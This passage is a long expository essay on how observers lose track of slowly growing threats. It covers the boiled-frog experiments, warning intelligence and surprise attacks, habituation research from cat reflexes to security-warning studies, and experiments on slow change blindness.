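# Habituation, change blindness and shifting baselines in judging slowly growing threats

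## How an observer can lose track of a growing threat

People judge how dangerous something is partly by comparing it with what they have recently seen. This works well when a danger arrives suddenly, but less well when it repeats many times without doing harm or grows a little at a time, because their standard of comparison can shift with it. Psychologists, ecologists and intelligence analysts have studied versions of this problem, mostly separately and under different names. The same worry comes up about shrinking fish stocks, tornado warnings, Hamas's training before its attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, and the way people rate AI systems.

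Most people know this problem from the story of the boiled frog, which jumps out of hot water but stays in cool water that is slowly heated, and dies. A Chicago Tribune columnist used the story in 1960 to warn against a thaw in the Cold War, and Al Gore applied it to global warming in *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006). Journalists still use it. Slashdot's *'Boiling Frog' Effect Makes People Oblivious To Threat of Climate Crisis*, a repost of a Guardian report, uses "boiling frog effect" to mean that people revise their idea of normal as extreme weather events become more common.

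### What happened to the frogs

The story goes back to experiments in the 1860s, when Friedrich Goltz, a German physiologist looking for the seat of the soul, warmed frogs in a water bath. (The encyclopedia entry *Goltz, Friedrich Leopold* dates his "cooking test" to 1860; other accounts put it in 1869.) A frog whose brain Goltz had removed sat still as the water warmed, but an intact frog tried to escape once the water reached 25 °C. Goltz heated the water from 17.5 °C to 56 °C in about ten minutes, or nearly 4 °C a minute, so the heating was gradual only in a loose sense. At that speed, the intact frog's response undermines the story's moral.

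In 1872, A. Heinzmann raised the temperature much more slowly, from about 21 °C to 37.5 °C over 90 minutes, or less than 0.2 °C a minute. He reported that even normal frogs made no attempt to leave. Carl Fratscher supported this finding in 1875. In two of his trials, an intact frog sat two-thirds submerged while the water warmed from about 20 °C to between 36 °C and 38 °C over roughly two and a quarter hours, and at some point the frog stopped breathing. In another trial, he started at the same slow pace, then turned up the flame so that the water went from 26 °C to 29 °C in five minutes. That frog became very agitated and tried to get out.

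The American biologist William Sedgwick concluded in 1888 that Goltz and Heinzmann disagreed because they had heated the water at different rates, and that even a normal frog will not react if the water warms slowly enough. In 1897 the psychologist Edward Scripture wrote that a live frog "can actually be boiled" without moving. But at the rate he quoted, 0.002 °C a second for two and a half hours, the water would have warmed by only 18 °C, which is not enough to boil a frog.

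Modern biologists reject the story. Victor Hutchison, a University of Oklahoma zoologist who spent years studying heat tolerance in reptiles and amphibians, called it an urban myth in The Philippine Star's *Are People Like Frogs?* (2007) and said that a slowly heated animal will always try to escape eventually. But the standard tests he has described elsewhere warm the water by about 1 °C a minute, more than five times Heinzmann's rate. They refute the story as people usually tell it but do little to contradict Heinzmann's and Fratscher's results.

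*Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits* (Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho, 2020) describes a more recent experiment with warming rates closer to the old ones. Young bullfrogs were put one at a time in a dry metal container with a loose, half-open lid and warmed by about 0.30 °C a minute on average. All 15 fully hydrated frogs climbed out, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C. Of 15 frogs that had dried out to 80% of their hydrated weight, eight stayed inside and died. A separate group of hydrated frogs lost the ability to turn themselves right side up at 36.8 °C, only about a degree above the temperature at which the other hydrated frogs had left. Some of the frogs in the experiment warmed about as slowly as Heinzmann's, though none as slowly as Fratscher's, and they were not in water.

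Some other animals do behave like the frog in the story. *Electrophysiological Investigation of Different Methods of Anesthesia in Lobster and Crayfish* describes experiments on three lobsters and seven crayfish in water that warmed from 7 °C to 40 °C at about 1 °C a minute. The animals died without apparent stress or movement. Their nerve signals, recorded with electrodes, were strongest between 7 °C and 20 °C and fell to baseline above 32 °C.

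So the story may contain a little truth, at heating rates far slower than most people who tell it have in mind, but it is a poor guide to how people misjudge threats. A frog in water at 38 °C may well have lost the use of its muscles, in which case its failure to escape is not a misjudgment. Fratscher's slowly warmed frogs stayed put between 26 and 29 °C, a range that sent another frog scrambling, which suggests that frogs react to the speed of warming as well as to the temperature. That evidence comes from three animals, and it illustrates only one way to miss a danger. A sentry or a fisheries scientist can also see a change clearly and consider it unimportant.

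### Four ways to lose track

An observer can change as a danger repeats or grows slowly. One such observer might be a soldier at a border post who watches an army camp on the other side.

An observer may habituate, meaning that his response to a repeated stimulus weakens through learning. Psychologists have criteria for telling this apart from tired senses or muscles. For example, a soldier may hear the guns across the border fire in practice every morning. In the first week he runs to his telescope, but by the tenth week he still hears the guns and goes on with his breakfast.

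An observer may miss a growing threat because of slow change blindness. This is the failure to notice a large, visible change that is too gradual to draw attention, even when nothing interrupts the view. If a camp gains one tent a week, an observer who looks at it every day may not notice it growing, though comparing photographs from January and June would make the growth obvious.

An observer's idea of normal may be wrong from the start. Ecologists use the term shifting baseline syndrome for people losing knowledge of earlier conditions and taking a poorer environment to be normal. Similarly, a replacement soldier who arrives at the border in June assumes that the camp he sees has always been there. The geographer Jared Diamond's term creeping normality covers a related case, in which year-to-year fluctuation hides a slow trend. For example, the camp grows every summer and shrinks every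 winter, and nobody notices that it shrinks a little less each winter.

A soldier may also see every sign of a threat, report it, and not be believed. In the cry-wolf effect, people respond less to warnings because earlier ones proved false. Suppose the soldier has reported an imminent attack three times and no attack came. When he reports a fourth, his captain may have become worse at telling real threats from harmless activity, or may demand more evidence than he used to.

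| | Does the observer see the change? | Does it seem normal? | Does it seem to call for action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Yes, each time | It becomes familiar | Less and less, often without any conscious decision |
| Slow change blindness | No | The question never comes up | No |
| Shifting baselines | Only today's level, without the distance from earlier levels | Yes | No, because nothing looks wrong |
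| Creeping normality | Only the ups and downs, without the trend | Yes | No, because each year resembles the last |
| Cry-wolf effect | Yes | Not necessarily; it can look alarming | No, because the warning is probably false again |

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A dated photograph helps the soldier who cannot see the camp growing, but not the captain, who has seen the photographs and expects another false alarm.

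Recalibration can describe any change in an observer's standard of comparison that recent experience causes. The term applies to the replacement soldier and to the captain, who now holds reports to a higher standard of proof. It may not apply to the soldier who missed the extra tents, because his standard may have stayed the same and he never noticed a change to compare with it.

### Warning intelligence

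Governments employ people to avoid these mistakes. Warning intelligence is the branch of intelligence that tries to alert leaders to an attack or crisis in time for them to act. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell 2024), a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, takes its account largely from Cynthia Grabo, a warning specialist at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Grabo describes the job as anticipating what potentially hostile parties will do, and above all whether they are preparing to attack. A warning has to get someone to act, whereas ordinary intelligence reporting can stop at describing what has happened.

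The basic unit of the work is the indicator, which is any development or piece of information that gives some insight into what an enemy is likely to do. A field hospital going up in the camp across the border would be one. As Hanauer and Connell describe the craft, it has four steps:

1. Analysts identify the indicators that matter.
2. They separate those indicators from the background chatter.
3. They put individual reports into a wider context. Fighters may be drilling at a border fence, and the same fighters may be short of ammunition. Both reports can be true, and they point in opposite directions.
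4. They tell the decision-makers, early enough, credibly and persuasively.

Recalibration can cause problems at the first step. The CIA's Sherman Kent Center, which studies analytic methods, regards departures from the norm as the most valuable indicators, and what counts as a departure depends on what the analyst considers normal. If the camp grows by 5% a month, an analyst who compares it with last month's camp never sees a departure of more than 5%. Comparing it with last year's figure would show that it has grown by almost 80%.

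The last step, warning policymakers, can also go wrong. Jack Davis, writing for the Kent Center, pointed out that analysts who wait for hard evidence tend to warn too late, while those who warn without it tend not to convince anyone. Grabo held that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows that it is a warning, and that analysts often have to repeat it as the situation develops. But repeated warnings come to sound alike, and an analyst who follows Grabo's advice about a slowly growing threat will probably issue several before anything happens. Each will look like a false alarm in the meantime.

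### Other reasons why surprise attacks succeed

Historians of intelligence have other explanations for missed attacks besides moving standards. Erik Dahl, an American scholar of surprise attacks, sorts these explanations into three schools.

Members of the traditional school blame judgment, holding that the signs are usually there in hindsight but that people misread them because of groupthink, mirror-imaging (assuming that the enemy reasons as one's own side would) and other biases. The classic example is Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, which found that the relevant reports existed but lay among a mass of irrelevant ones. Michael Handel and Richard Betts add that analysts often do warn policymakers, who do not believe them.

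An old formula helps to show how this can happen without any recalibration. J. David Singer proposed in 1958 that people perceive threat roughly as

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent.

If leaders are convinced that an enemy has no wish to attack, the second factor is close to zero, and so is the product, however large the first factor becomes. Such leaders can know that an army has doubled in size, remember how big it used to be, and feel no more threatened than before. A belief that they formed ten years earlier and never revisited is a dangerous bias, but it is not recalibration, because recent experience did not change it.

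The reformist school blames poor organisation. Agencies fail to share information, or no one in particular is responsible for warning. The United States had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning from 1979 until around 2010, when the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, abolished the post, arguing that every officer is a warning officer. Two former chairs of the National Intelligence Council, Robert Hutchings and Gregory Treverton, objected that when a task belongs to everyone, no one is accountable for it. Reformists are the more optimistic camp, since it is easier to reorganise agencies than to change how people think.

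The contrarian school blames warning failures on collection, arguing that spies and sensors never picked up anything specific enough to act on. A US task force on intelligence warning disagreed in 1992, writing that no major warning failure of the previous five decades came from "a simple dearth of information". I doubt that this settles the question, because Ariel Levite's reply to this kind of claim seems a good one.

 

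Levite argues that accurate signals may not have existed beforehand, and that people who already know the outcome pick out reports that merely resemble what happened. The task force was in that position, since it was looking back at famous failures. Dahl's work suggests a middle ground, in which broad warnings are fairly easy to find but too vague to act on, while precise ones are useful but rare. Leaders who ignore a vague warning may not have changed their standards for judging threats.

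Recalibration belongs with the traditional school as one of several biases, and it makes a narrower claim than the others. It requires that the reports reached the observer and that he discounted them because of what he had recently experienced.

### Three questions for every case

Those conditions suggest three questions to ask wherever someone says that people got used to a threat.

1. Was the change visible? An observer cannot grow used to something that he had no means of detecting. The best evidence is a record from the time, such as a log, a photograph or a report up the chain of command, because memories that people form after a disaster suffer from the hindsight that Levite describes.

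2. Did the observer's standard move? Surprise alone does not establish this. The strongest evidence is the same observer judging the same thing differently at two dates, with recent experience as the only plausible reason. Experimenters can arrange that. Historians almost never can, and usually have to infer a moved standard from what people wrote and did.

3. Would a rival explanation do as well? The observer may have been busy with another enemy, or the enemy may have deceived him, or he may have held a fixed belief all along. He may also have been reasonable. A drill is evidence of a coming attack only so far as drills are more common before attacks than at other times, and an analyst who shrugs at the fiftieth harmless drill may have learned something true about drills. If one of these accounts fits the record equally well, the case is weak evidence for recalibration.

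## Habituation, from a cat's leg reflex to computer security warnings

Researchers study habituation by repeating one stimulus and recording how the response changes. Much of the field goes back to Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer, who studied a reflex in the cat's hind leg and published *Habituation: A Model Phenomenon for the Study of Neuronal Substrates of Behavior* in 1966.

Thompson and Spencer cut the cats' spinal cords, disconnecting the brain from the hind legs. A mild shock to the skin still made the leg bend, because the nerve circuit for this reflex runs entirely through the lower part of the cord. The leg bent less and less as the researchers repeated the shock, but after a pause, it bent strongly again. The cat can't have decided that the shock was harmless, since its brain could not affect the leg. So a response to a repeated stimulus can fade without any judgment about the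 stimulus.

### Ruling out tired muscles

The leg might also have bent less because the skin had stopped registering the shock or because the muscle was tired. To check, Spencer, Thompson and a colleague bypassed the skin by stimulating nerves directly, and recorded the signals arriving at the motor neurons, the cells that drive the muscle. The signals held steady at one pulse every 30 seconds. When the rate rose to one pulse a second, the signals that travelled through intermediate nerve cells in the spinal cord shrank, and they recovered when the researchers went back to the slower rate. Signals that reached the motor neurons by a direct route stayed the same throughout, so the weakening occurred in the intermediate cells.

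In an intact animal, researchers can use a second stimulus instead. The encyclopedia article *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* gives the example of a cat that turns its head towards a ringing bell, but less and less as the ringing continues. If a mouse runs past and the bell then rings again, the cat may turn its head once more. This recovery, called dishabituation, shows that the cat could hear the bell and move its neck all along. Recordings from the first relay in the cat's auditory system also show the same electrical activity as when the bell first rang.

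*The mechanism of dishabituation*, a study of people's skin responses, distinguishes a strong response to a new stimulus from a stronger response to the old one afterwards. Only the renewed response to the old stimulus counts as dishabituation. A border guard who looks up when a plane flies over has shown only that he notices planes, but if he also looks up at the usual morning gunfire the next day, he had habituated to the guns.

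### The ten characteristics

Thompson and Spencer drew up a list of nine characteristics of habituation. Catharine Rankin and colleagues revised it in *Habituation Revisited* (2009) and added a tenth, and Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, quote all ten. For the soldier at the border post who hears gunfire every morning, the list would mean roughly this if his attention behaved like a reflex:

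1. His response shrinks with repetition until it levels off. It may grow for a while first.
2. If the guns fall silent for a time, his response recovers at least partly.
3. After several rounds of drills and quiet, he stops responding sooner or more completely each time. An enemy who drills every spring would get less of his attention every spring.
4. Frequent firing wears down his response faster than occasional firing does. Once the response has levelled off, it also comes back faster after frequent firing.
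5. He gets used to faint guns faster than to loud ones, and he may never get used to very loud ones.
6. Firing that continues after his response has levelled off still has an effect. For example, it can delay his recovery once the guns stop.
7. Habituation is partly specific to the stimulus, so he would respond more to a gun that sounds different.
8. An unrelated event can revive his response to the ordinary guns.
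9. That event revives him less each time it happens, which is bad news for a commander who relies on surprise inspections to keep him alert.
10. Some patterns of repetition leave effects that last for hours, days or weeks.

How much and how quickly a habituated response recovers depends on the response. Askew (1969), in *Effects of Stimulus Intensity and Intertrial Interval on Habituation*, studied how rats shake their heads when stimulated. He found one kind of weakening that wore off in about 100 seconds and another from which the rats had recovered only 70–80% after half an hour.

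A quieter sound can also revive a habituated response. *Generalization and dishabituation of the orienting response* reports an experiment on 84 young male twins, with each pair split between two groups. One group heard 32 tones at 95 decibels, one every 33 seconds. The other heard the same series, except that the 22nd tone was 65 decibels. The quieter tone produced a larger skin response than the loud tone in the same position, and the responses to the loud tones that followed grew as well. By analogy, the soldier may notice a morning when the guns are unusually quiet.

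The list does not make clear what should happen when a threat escalates. The soldier should habituate quickly to weak and frequent activity, but louder guns are a new stimulus and ought to wake him up. Whether they do presumably depends on how much louder they get at each step.

### Two processes at once

Repetition can also make a response stronger. Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that repeated stimulation sets off two processes, which develop independently in the nervous system and interact to produce the behaviour. Habituation weakens the pathway from that stimulus to its response. Sensitization raises the animal's general arousal, strengthening its responses to other stimuli too. *Dual Process Theory*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, summarizes this as behaviour = H + S, where habituation lowers the response and sensitization raises it.

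This explains several items on the list. Sensitization tends to be stronger early in a series and habituation later, according to *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches*, which is why a response may grow before it shrinks. Weak stimuli cause little arousal to offset the habituation. Dishabituation, on this account, comes from added arousal. The mouse excites the cat, and the excited cat turns towards the bell even though it is still habituated to it. The quiet tone in the experiment on twins is harder to explain this way, since a quieter sound ought to arouse people less. It fits better with the older theory of Evgeny Sokolov, a Soviet psychologist who held that the brain compares each stimulus with a stored model and responds when the two don't match.

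Sensitization is a reason to doubt that people always get used to a repeated danger. In *Repeated elicitation of the acoustic startle reflex leads to sensitisation*, Götz and Janik (2011) played sounds to captive grey seals. Some sounds reached full volume almost instantly, which triggers the startle reflex, and others reached the same volume more slowly. The seals that heard the sudden sounds became more and more inclined to flee, and eventually avoided even a familiar source of food near the loudspeaker. Those that heard the slower sounds got used to them, so suddenness seems to have made the difference.

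### Why a falling response may mislead

Colwill, Lattal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Habituation* that measuring how far a response falls during training isn't enough to measure habituation. An animal that has just heard a tone may respond less to the next one because so little time has passed, and the effect may be gone an hour later. To compare what animals learn from different kinds of training, researchers need to give them all the same test afterwards.

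In experiments in 1970, Michael Davis played startling tones to some rats every 2 seconds and to others every 16 seconds. The rats on the fast schedule startled less during training, but the rats on the slow schedule startled less when Davis later tested both groups under the same conditions. Judging by the training alone would have given the wrong answer about which rats had habituated more. This implies that a burst of drills in one week may reduce a sentry's response without a lasting effect, while the same number of drills spread over a year might dull it for longer.

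Allan Wagner, an American psychologist who worked with Davis, later built a mathematical model that produces both effects. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues ran it in computer simulations. The model represents a stimulus as a large set of elements that can be resting, active or temporarily spent:

- A tone makes 80% of the resting elements active, and the size of the response depends on how many are active.
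- At each moment after that, 10% of the active elements become spent.
- At each moment, 2% of the spent elements return to rest.

If a second tone comes 32 moments after the first, only about half of the elements are back at rest, so the response is about half as large. Given enough time they all return to rest, which explains why the response recovers after a pause. To explain effects that last from one day to the next, Wagner added a second mechanism, in which the animal learns to associate the tone with the place where it hears it. The place then leads the animal to expect the tone, so fewer elements are at rest when the tone comes.

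In the simulations, a weak stimulus reduced responses more within a session, but a strong one led to smaller responses when both conditions were given the same test the next day. If the model is right, the fifth characteristic on the list may describe how animals respond during training better than what they learn.

Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, also review experimental evidence that habituation can be specific to the setting in which it developed. A soldier who has stopped hearing the guns at one post might notice them again at another a few miles along the border. At least some habituation therefore looks more like learning what to expect than like a reflex wearing out. But such learning can't explain all habituation, because Thompson and Spencer's cats habituated with no help from the brain.

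### Tones that grew louder

The experiment closest to a slowly escalating threat is Davis and Wagner's *Habituation of Startle Response under Incremental Sequence of Stimulus Intensities* (1969). They exposed four groups of rats to 750 tones each:

- One group heard tones that rose gradually from 83 to 120 decibels, an increase of about 5,000 times in sound energy.
- One group heard tones from the same range in random order.
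- One group heard only tones of 100 decibels.
- One group heard only tones of 120 decibels.

Then all the rats heard tones of 120 decibels. The rats that had heard the tones rise startled the least.

The comparison groups make this result convincing. The rats that heard the random sequence were exposed to the same range of loudness, so the order must have made the difference. The rats that heard only 120-decibel tones had far more exposure to the test tone than the rats on the rising sequence, but they still startled more.

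One explanation, based on Groves and Thompson's theory, is that each tone in the rising series was only a little louder than the last, so habituation to one carried over to the next and no single tone caused much arousal. A rat that hears 120 decibels from the start is strongly aroused, which works against habituation.

Something similar happens in people. Fernando Ponce and colleagues, in *Habituation of the Eyeblink Response in Humans with Stimuli Presented in a Sequence of Incremental Intensity* (2011), played 110 tones to two groups of volunteers and measured how strongly they blinked. One group heard 90 decibels throughout, while the other heard tones that rose from 60 to 90 decibels in steps of 3. On the last ten tones, when both heard 90 decibels, the second group blinked less strongly. Earlier experiments on involuntary responses such as sweating had given less clear results, so the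 effect may not hold for every kind of response.

Davis and Wagner's finding is better evidence for the moral of the boiled frog than any of the experiments on frogs. It shows that a slow increase can weaken a response more than immediate exposure to the full intensity does. But the tones were harmless, so startling less did the rats no harm, and the experiment doesn't show that they would have stayed if the noise had become painful. It also doesn't show that they had come to think of 120 decibels as normal, since a startle reflex doesn't involve judging what is normal.

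### Security warnings

A computer warning is a better model of a threat report than a tone is, because it gives people something to judge and is meant to make them act. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed people security warnings during fMRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that, but it fell much less for warnings that changed their appearance each time. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, followed people for five days and found that the varied warnings kept their advantage throughout.

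The most detailed evidence comes from *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), which combined a laboratory experiment with a field experiment. In the laboratory, 15 people in their late teens and twenties lay in a scanner at the same time each day for five days in a row. They saw 260 images a day, for three seconds each. Twenty warnings appeared four times in identical form, and another 20 appeared in four versions, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The images also included pictures of ordinary software, 20 of them new each day. The new pictures were a check on fatigue, because a tired person would respond less to those as well.

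Participants' brain activity and eye movements both fell with repetition. Their eyes came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and about 7.4 times on the fifth.

The response partly recovered overnight. The scans showed significant recovery on days two, three and four but not on day five. Eye tracking showed an average gain of about 0.4 fixations from the last viewing on one day to the first on the next, which is small compared with the overall decline. Vance and colleagues also report that this recovery shrank over the week, but the evidence is weak. The scans did not support it, and their statistic for the eye-tracking result falls short of the usual threshold for significance. Varying the warnings slowed the decline without increasing the overnight recovery.

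The field experiment tested whether people who pay less attention also behave less safely. Vance and colleagues built an app store and asked students to download and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. The researchers falsely told the students that they had no connection with the store and couldn't vouch for its apps. Students were to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions: to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting. The 102 students who took part for at least seven days saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, about a third of them for risky apps.

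| | Rejected risky apps at the start | Rejected risky apps after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same warning every time | 87% | 55% |
| Warning with changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

The decline was gradual. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning cut the odds that a student would reject a risky app by about 2.7%. Over some 70 warnings, that takes the odds from about 8 to 1 down to little better than even. Each additional varied warning cut the odds by about 1.2%. A day or more away from the app store roughly doubled the odds of rejecting a risky app, though this result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

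The cry-wolf effect is another possible explanation, because none of the risky apps did any harm and the students may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that both groups had the same harmless experience, but only the group with unchanging warnings declined steeply. This is a good argument that habituation explains the 21-point gap between the groups, since students who had concluded that the warnings were false should not have cared what colour they were. The argument is weaker for the 11-point fall among students who saw the varied warnings, which could come from slower habituation, false alarms or students wanting to get the task over with.

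In the survey at the end, the students rated their concern about the four risky permissions at 6.03 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, against 1.97 for the safe ones. They still considered the risky permissions dangerous after three weeks in which many had clicked through warnings about those permissions. Vance and colleagues didn't ask the question at the start, and the students knew what the researchers wanted them to think. Still, it seems much more likely that the students' response to the warnings had weakened than that their idea of what is safe had changed.

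It is less clear how far habituation explains people's responses to real warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (2018), by Robert Reeder and colleagues, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment a warning appeared. Users had many reasons for obeying or ignoring the warnings, depending on the situation, and the researchers found no single dominant problem such as habituation. People are not good at reporting a process they aren't aware of, so the survey may have missed some habituation. But the experiments by Anderson, Vance and colleagues come from one group of collaborators, and their participants were mostly young adults at one American university. It would be very useful for another team to repeat them with older users and permissions that a real phone might request.

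### From a reflex to an organisation

Most of what researchers know about habituation concerns individuals. An army or an intelligence agency has no nervous system, but the people in it can habituate. A daily report in the same format and wording is much like the unchanging warning in the app store, and a captain who has read fifty of them may skim the next. Unlike a cat's spinal cord, though, the organization keeps the reports on file, so its staff can still read the first week's entry in the tenth week exactly as it was written.

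Organisations also replace their people. A replacement has not habituated to the guns, so he may respond to them as his predecessor first did, unless the others at the post tell him it is always like this.

An organisation can also reduce its response on purpose. Suppose the captain orders his men to stop reporting the morning gunfire because it wastes their time. This is a decision, made on a particular day for reasons he could probably state, although from outside it looks like habituation because the same stimulus now produces less of a response. Vance and colleagues make a similar point about security warnings, listing distraction, poor understanding and conscious decisions to ignore warnings among the reasons besides habituation why warnings fail.

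Historians could use the list of characteristics to tell habituation from an order to stop reporting. If the men at the post have habituated, a few quiet weeks or an unrelated scare should restore some of their response to the guns. An order would stay in force through the quiet weeks. The scare is a weaker test, because a frightened commander might cancel the order.

The warning experiments are also hard to apply to a military build-up because they lasted three weeks at most, whereas a build-up can last for years, with long gaps between exercises. Nobody has shown that a response that weakens over 15 working days keeps weakening over five years, or that it fails to recover during the gaps.

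## Slow change blindness and the failure to see gradual change

A soldier who never notices that a camp is slowly growing cannot get used to its growth. Psychologists have studied this failure to notice with pictures that change slowly while people look straight at them.

### How an interruption hides a change

A sudden change in a scene produces a brief signal, much like movement, that draws attention to the spot. Experimenters can hide this signal by interrupting the view. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) alternated two versions of a photograph, showing each for about a quarter of a second with a shorter blank in between. People needed many alternations, sometimes hundreds, to find differences they would have spotted at once without the blank. A blink, an eye movement or a cut in a film has the same effect. Simons and Levin (1998) found that people often didn't notice when someone else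 replaced the stranger they were talking to.

Rensink concluded that people need attention to see a change. A later experiment by O'Regan and others supports this. The picture stayed on the screen throughout, but when part of it changed, a few shapes appeared elsewhere on it, like mud hitting a windscreen. Observers who knew where to look could see the change happen, but many of the others missed it.

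### Changes in full view

Most researchers assumed that a change would draw attention if nothing else in the picture moved. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) tested this in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, using pairs of photographs in which an object appeared or vanished, or something changed colour. A computer faded one picture into the other over 12 seconds, in steps small enough to look smooth. Observers knew that something would change and had to click on it at the end. A different group saw the first picture for about 11 seconds, then a blank for a quarter of a second, then the altered picture.

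The observers found about as many of the appearing and vanishing objects in the gradual version as in the interrupted one. Simons and colleagues suspected that half-faded objects had given the change away, since a see-through chimney looks odd. A colour halfway between two others looks ordinary, and colour changes were harder to find in the gradual version than in the interrupted one. The size of the altered area, which ranged from a fraction of 1% of the picture to about 12%, made no measurable difference.

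Some of the correct clicks were lucky guesses. A third group saw only one picture from each pair and had to guess what the researchers had altered. They picked the right spot for 16% of the object changes and 20% of the colour changes. If observers who missed a change guessed equally well, then observers saw only about 14% of the gradual colour changes and 26% of the interrupted ones.

David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006), in *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, tested a kind of change that people are supposed to be good at noticing. Each scene showed three actors, one of whom changed over 12 seconds from a neutral expression to an emotional one, or the reverse. Observers were told to look for a gradual change and press a key when they saw it, but only 15% did so on any one viewing. They noticed gradual changes to the colour of a garment or an object in the same scenes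 even less often.

The largest dataset comes from Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*. They showed 923 people a 20-second cartoon video in which a large object near the centre, such as a car, slowly changed colour over 16 seconds. One to three smaller details also changed, each over one second. Afterwards, viewers reported 44% of the quick changes, but 12% of viewers mentioned the slow one.

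| | What changed | Noticed when gradual | Noticed across a blank | Noticed when quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simons and colleagues | An object appeared or vanished | 64% | 57% | 97% |
| Simons and colleagues | Colour | 31% | 41% | 92% |
| David and colleagues | Facial expression | 15% | About three times as often as gradual | 84% |
| Frey and colleagues | Colour of a large central object | 12% | Not tested | Nearly 80% (three videos only) |

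Nobody had noticed the slow drift in the three videos in the bottom right-hand corner, so the colours can't have been too similar to tell apart. To check whether the quick changes had distracted people, Frey and colleagues removed them, and 58 new viewers still noticed only 4 of 174 slow changes. The viewers sat at home with no eye tracker, so some may not have been looking at the car. But when the researchers asked 50 people to fix their eyes on the centre at the start and end of each video, they noticed only one change in 250 viewings.

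### What people remember of a change they missed

Simons and colleagues attribute the failure to attention. Their observers could see the change if they happened to be attending to the right spot, but the signal was too weak to draw their attention there. This explains why people don't see the change happening, but not why they fail to work out at the end that the car has changed from yellow to orange.

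People may miss slow changes because their memory of a scene updates as the scene changes. Hollingworth and Henderson (2004), in *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, rotated a view of a scene one degree at a time. A short blank separated the steps, so this was not quite a change in uninterrupted view. According to Laloyaux, Devue and colleagues (2007), in *Undetected changes in visible stimuli influence subsequent decisions*, half the participants were still unaware of any change after 48 degrees. For people who had missed a rotation of 20 or 30 degrees, Hollingworth and Henderson then returned the scene to its starting position in a single step. Most of them saw that change clearly, so they must have been comparing the original view with a memory of the rotated one, although they believed that nothing had rotated.

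Hollingworth and Henderson suggest that the visual system ignores small differences between successive views to avoid false alarms. The eyes and head move constantly and the brain corrects for this imperfectly, so small mismatches arise even when nothing in the world has changed. On this account, the visual system attributes differences below some threshold to its own error, and a slow change goes unnoticed because each step stays below that threshold.

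Laloyaux and colleagues tested whether a change that people miss still affects what they choose afterwards. They asked 49 students to memorise faces without telling them that some would change, and 35 noticed nothing. After each scene, the students picked the face they had seen from five versions, running from the first expression to the last. For changing faces, they most often chose the version three-quarters of the way along, and they were less confident than they were about faces that had stayed the same. Their lower confidence might mean that they sensed something was wrong, or that the question was harder because they had seen all five versions. The researchers admit that guessing, combined with a better memory for the latest frames, could produce the same pattern.

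Another possibility is that people remember both the old state and the new one but never compare them. There is good evidence for this in ordinary change blindness. In a 2004 study by Stephen Mitroff, Simons and Levin, people who had missed a switch between two objects could still pick out both the old object and the new one better than chance.

Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, tested whether this also holds for slow changes. They used the same kind of video, then covered the picture for about a second while a recorded voice named the object. When the cover came off, the object had its first colour, its last colour or some other colour, and viewers said whether it matched the colour they had seen just before the cover. The cover was either plain grey, which leaves very short-lived visual memories intact, or a busy cartoon, which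 erases them.

With the grey cover, viewers accepted the last colour more often than the first, so they had a fairly precise memory of the recent past. With the cartoon, they accepted the first, middle and last colours at similar rates, but were much less willing to accept a colour from the other side of the colour wheel. In a further experiment, the object stayed one colour, and after the cartoon viewers accepted a neighbouring colour they had never seen about as readily as the true one. After more than a moment, viewers therefore seem to remember only an approximate colour, such as "yellow or orange".

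Frey and colleagues conclude that comparing the two memories might not have helped, because the precise one doesn't last long enough and the lasting one is too vague for people to tell yellow from orange. They predict that people should notice a slow change between very different colours, since even the vague memory is enough to tell those apart. If people miss such changes too, the failure to compare becomes the better explanation.

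In their own earlier videos, the drift from blue to yellow was the easiest to spot, but only about a quarter of viewers reported it. Even a vague memory of the starting colour should have been enough to notice the change. The two sets of experiments used different people and somewhat different colours, so this only hints that people often don't compare the current colour with the earlier one, even when they could.

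*Slow change blindness from serial dependence* argues against explanations that rely on a "before" and an "after", because they come from experiments with an interruption, and a continuous change has no such clear states. It proposes that people see a slowly changing object as more like its recent past than it really is. If so, part of the change is missing from what they see, before memory is involved.

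The most important of these ideas for judging threats is that memory updates without our noticing. When Hollingworth and Henderson brought back the original view, viewers saw that as a change. A soldier whose memory worked this way over months would be startled by a photograph of the camp in January. That would count as recalibration, even though he never noticed the changes he was adjusting to.

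### Pictures that came slowly into focus

Intelligence analysts mostly interpret reports rather than watch a scene change. The study usually cited to link visual perception to this kind of judgement is an experiment that Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter published in 1964. They showed adults pictures of common objects that started out of focus and slowly sharpened. People took longer to recognise an object when the picture started more blurred and when they looked at the blur for longer. Bruner and Potter thought this was partly because people had formed a guess from poor evidence and found it hard to give up.

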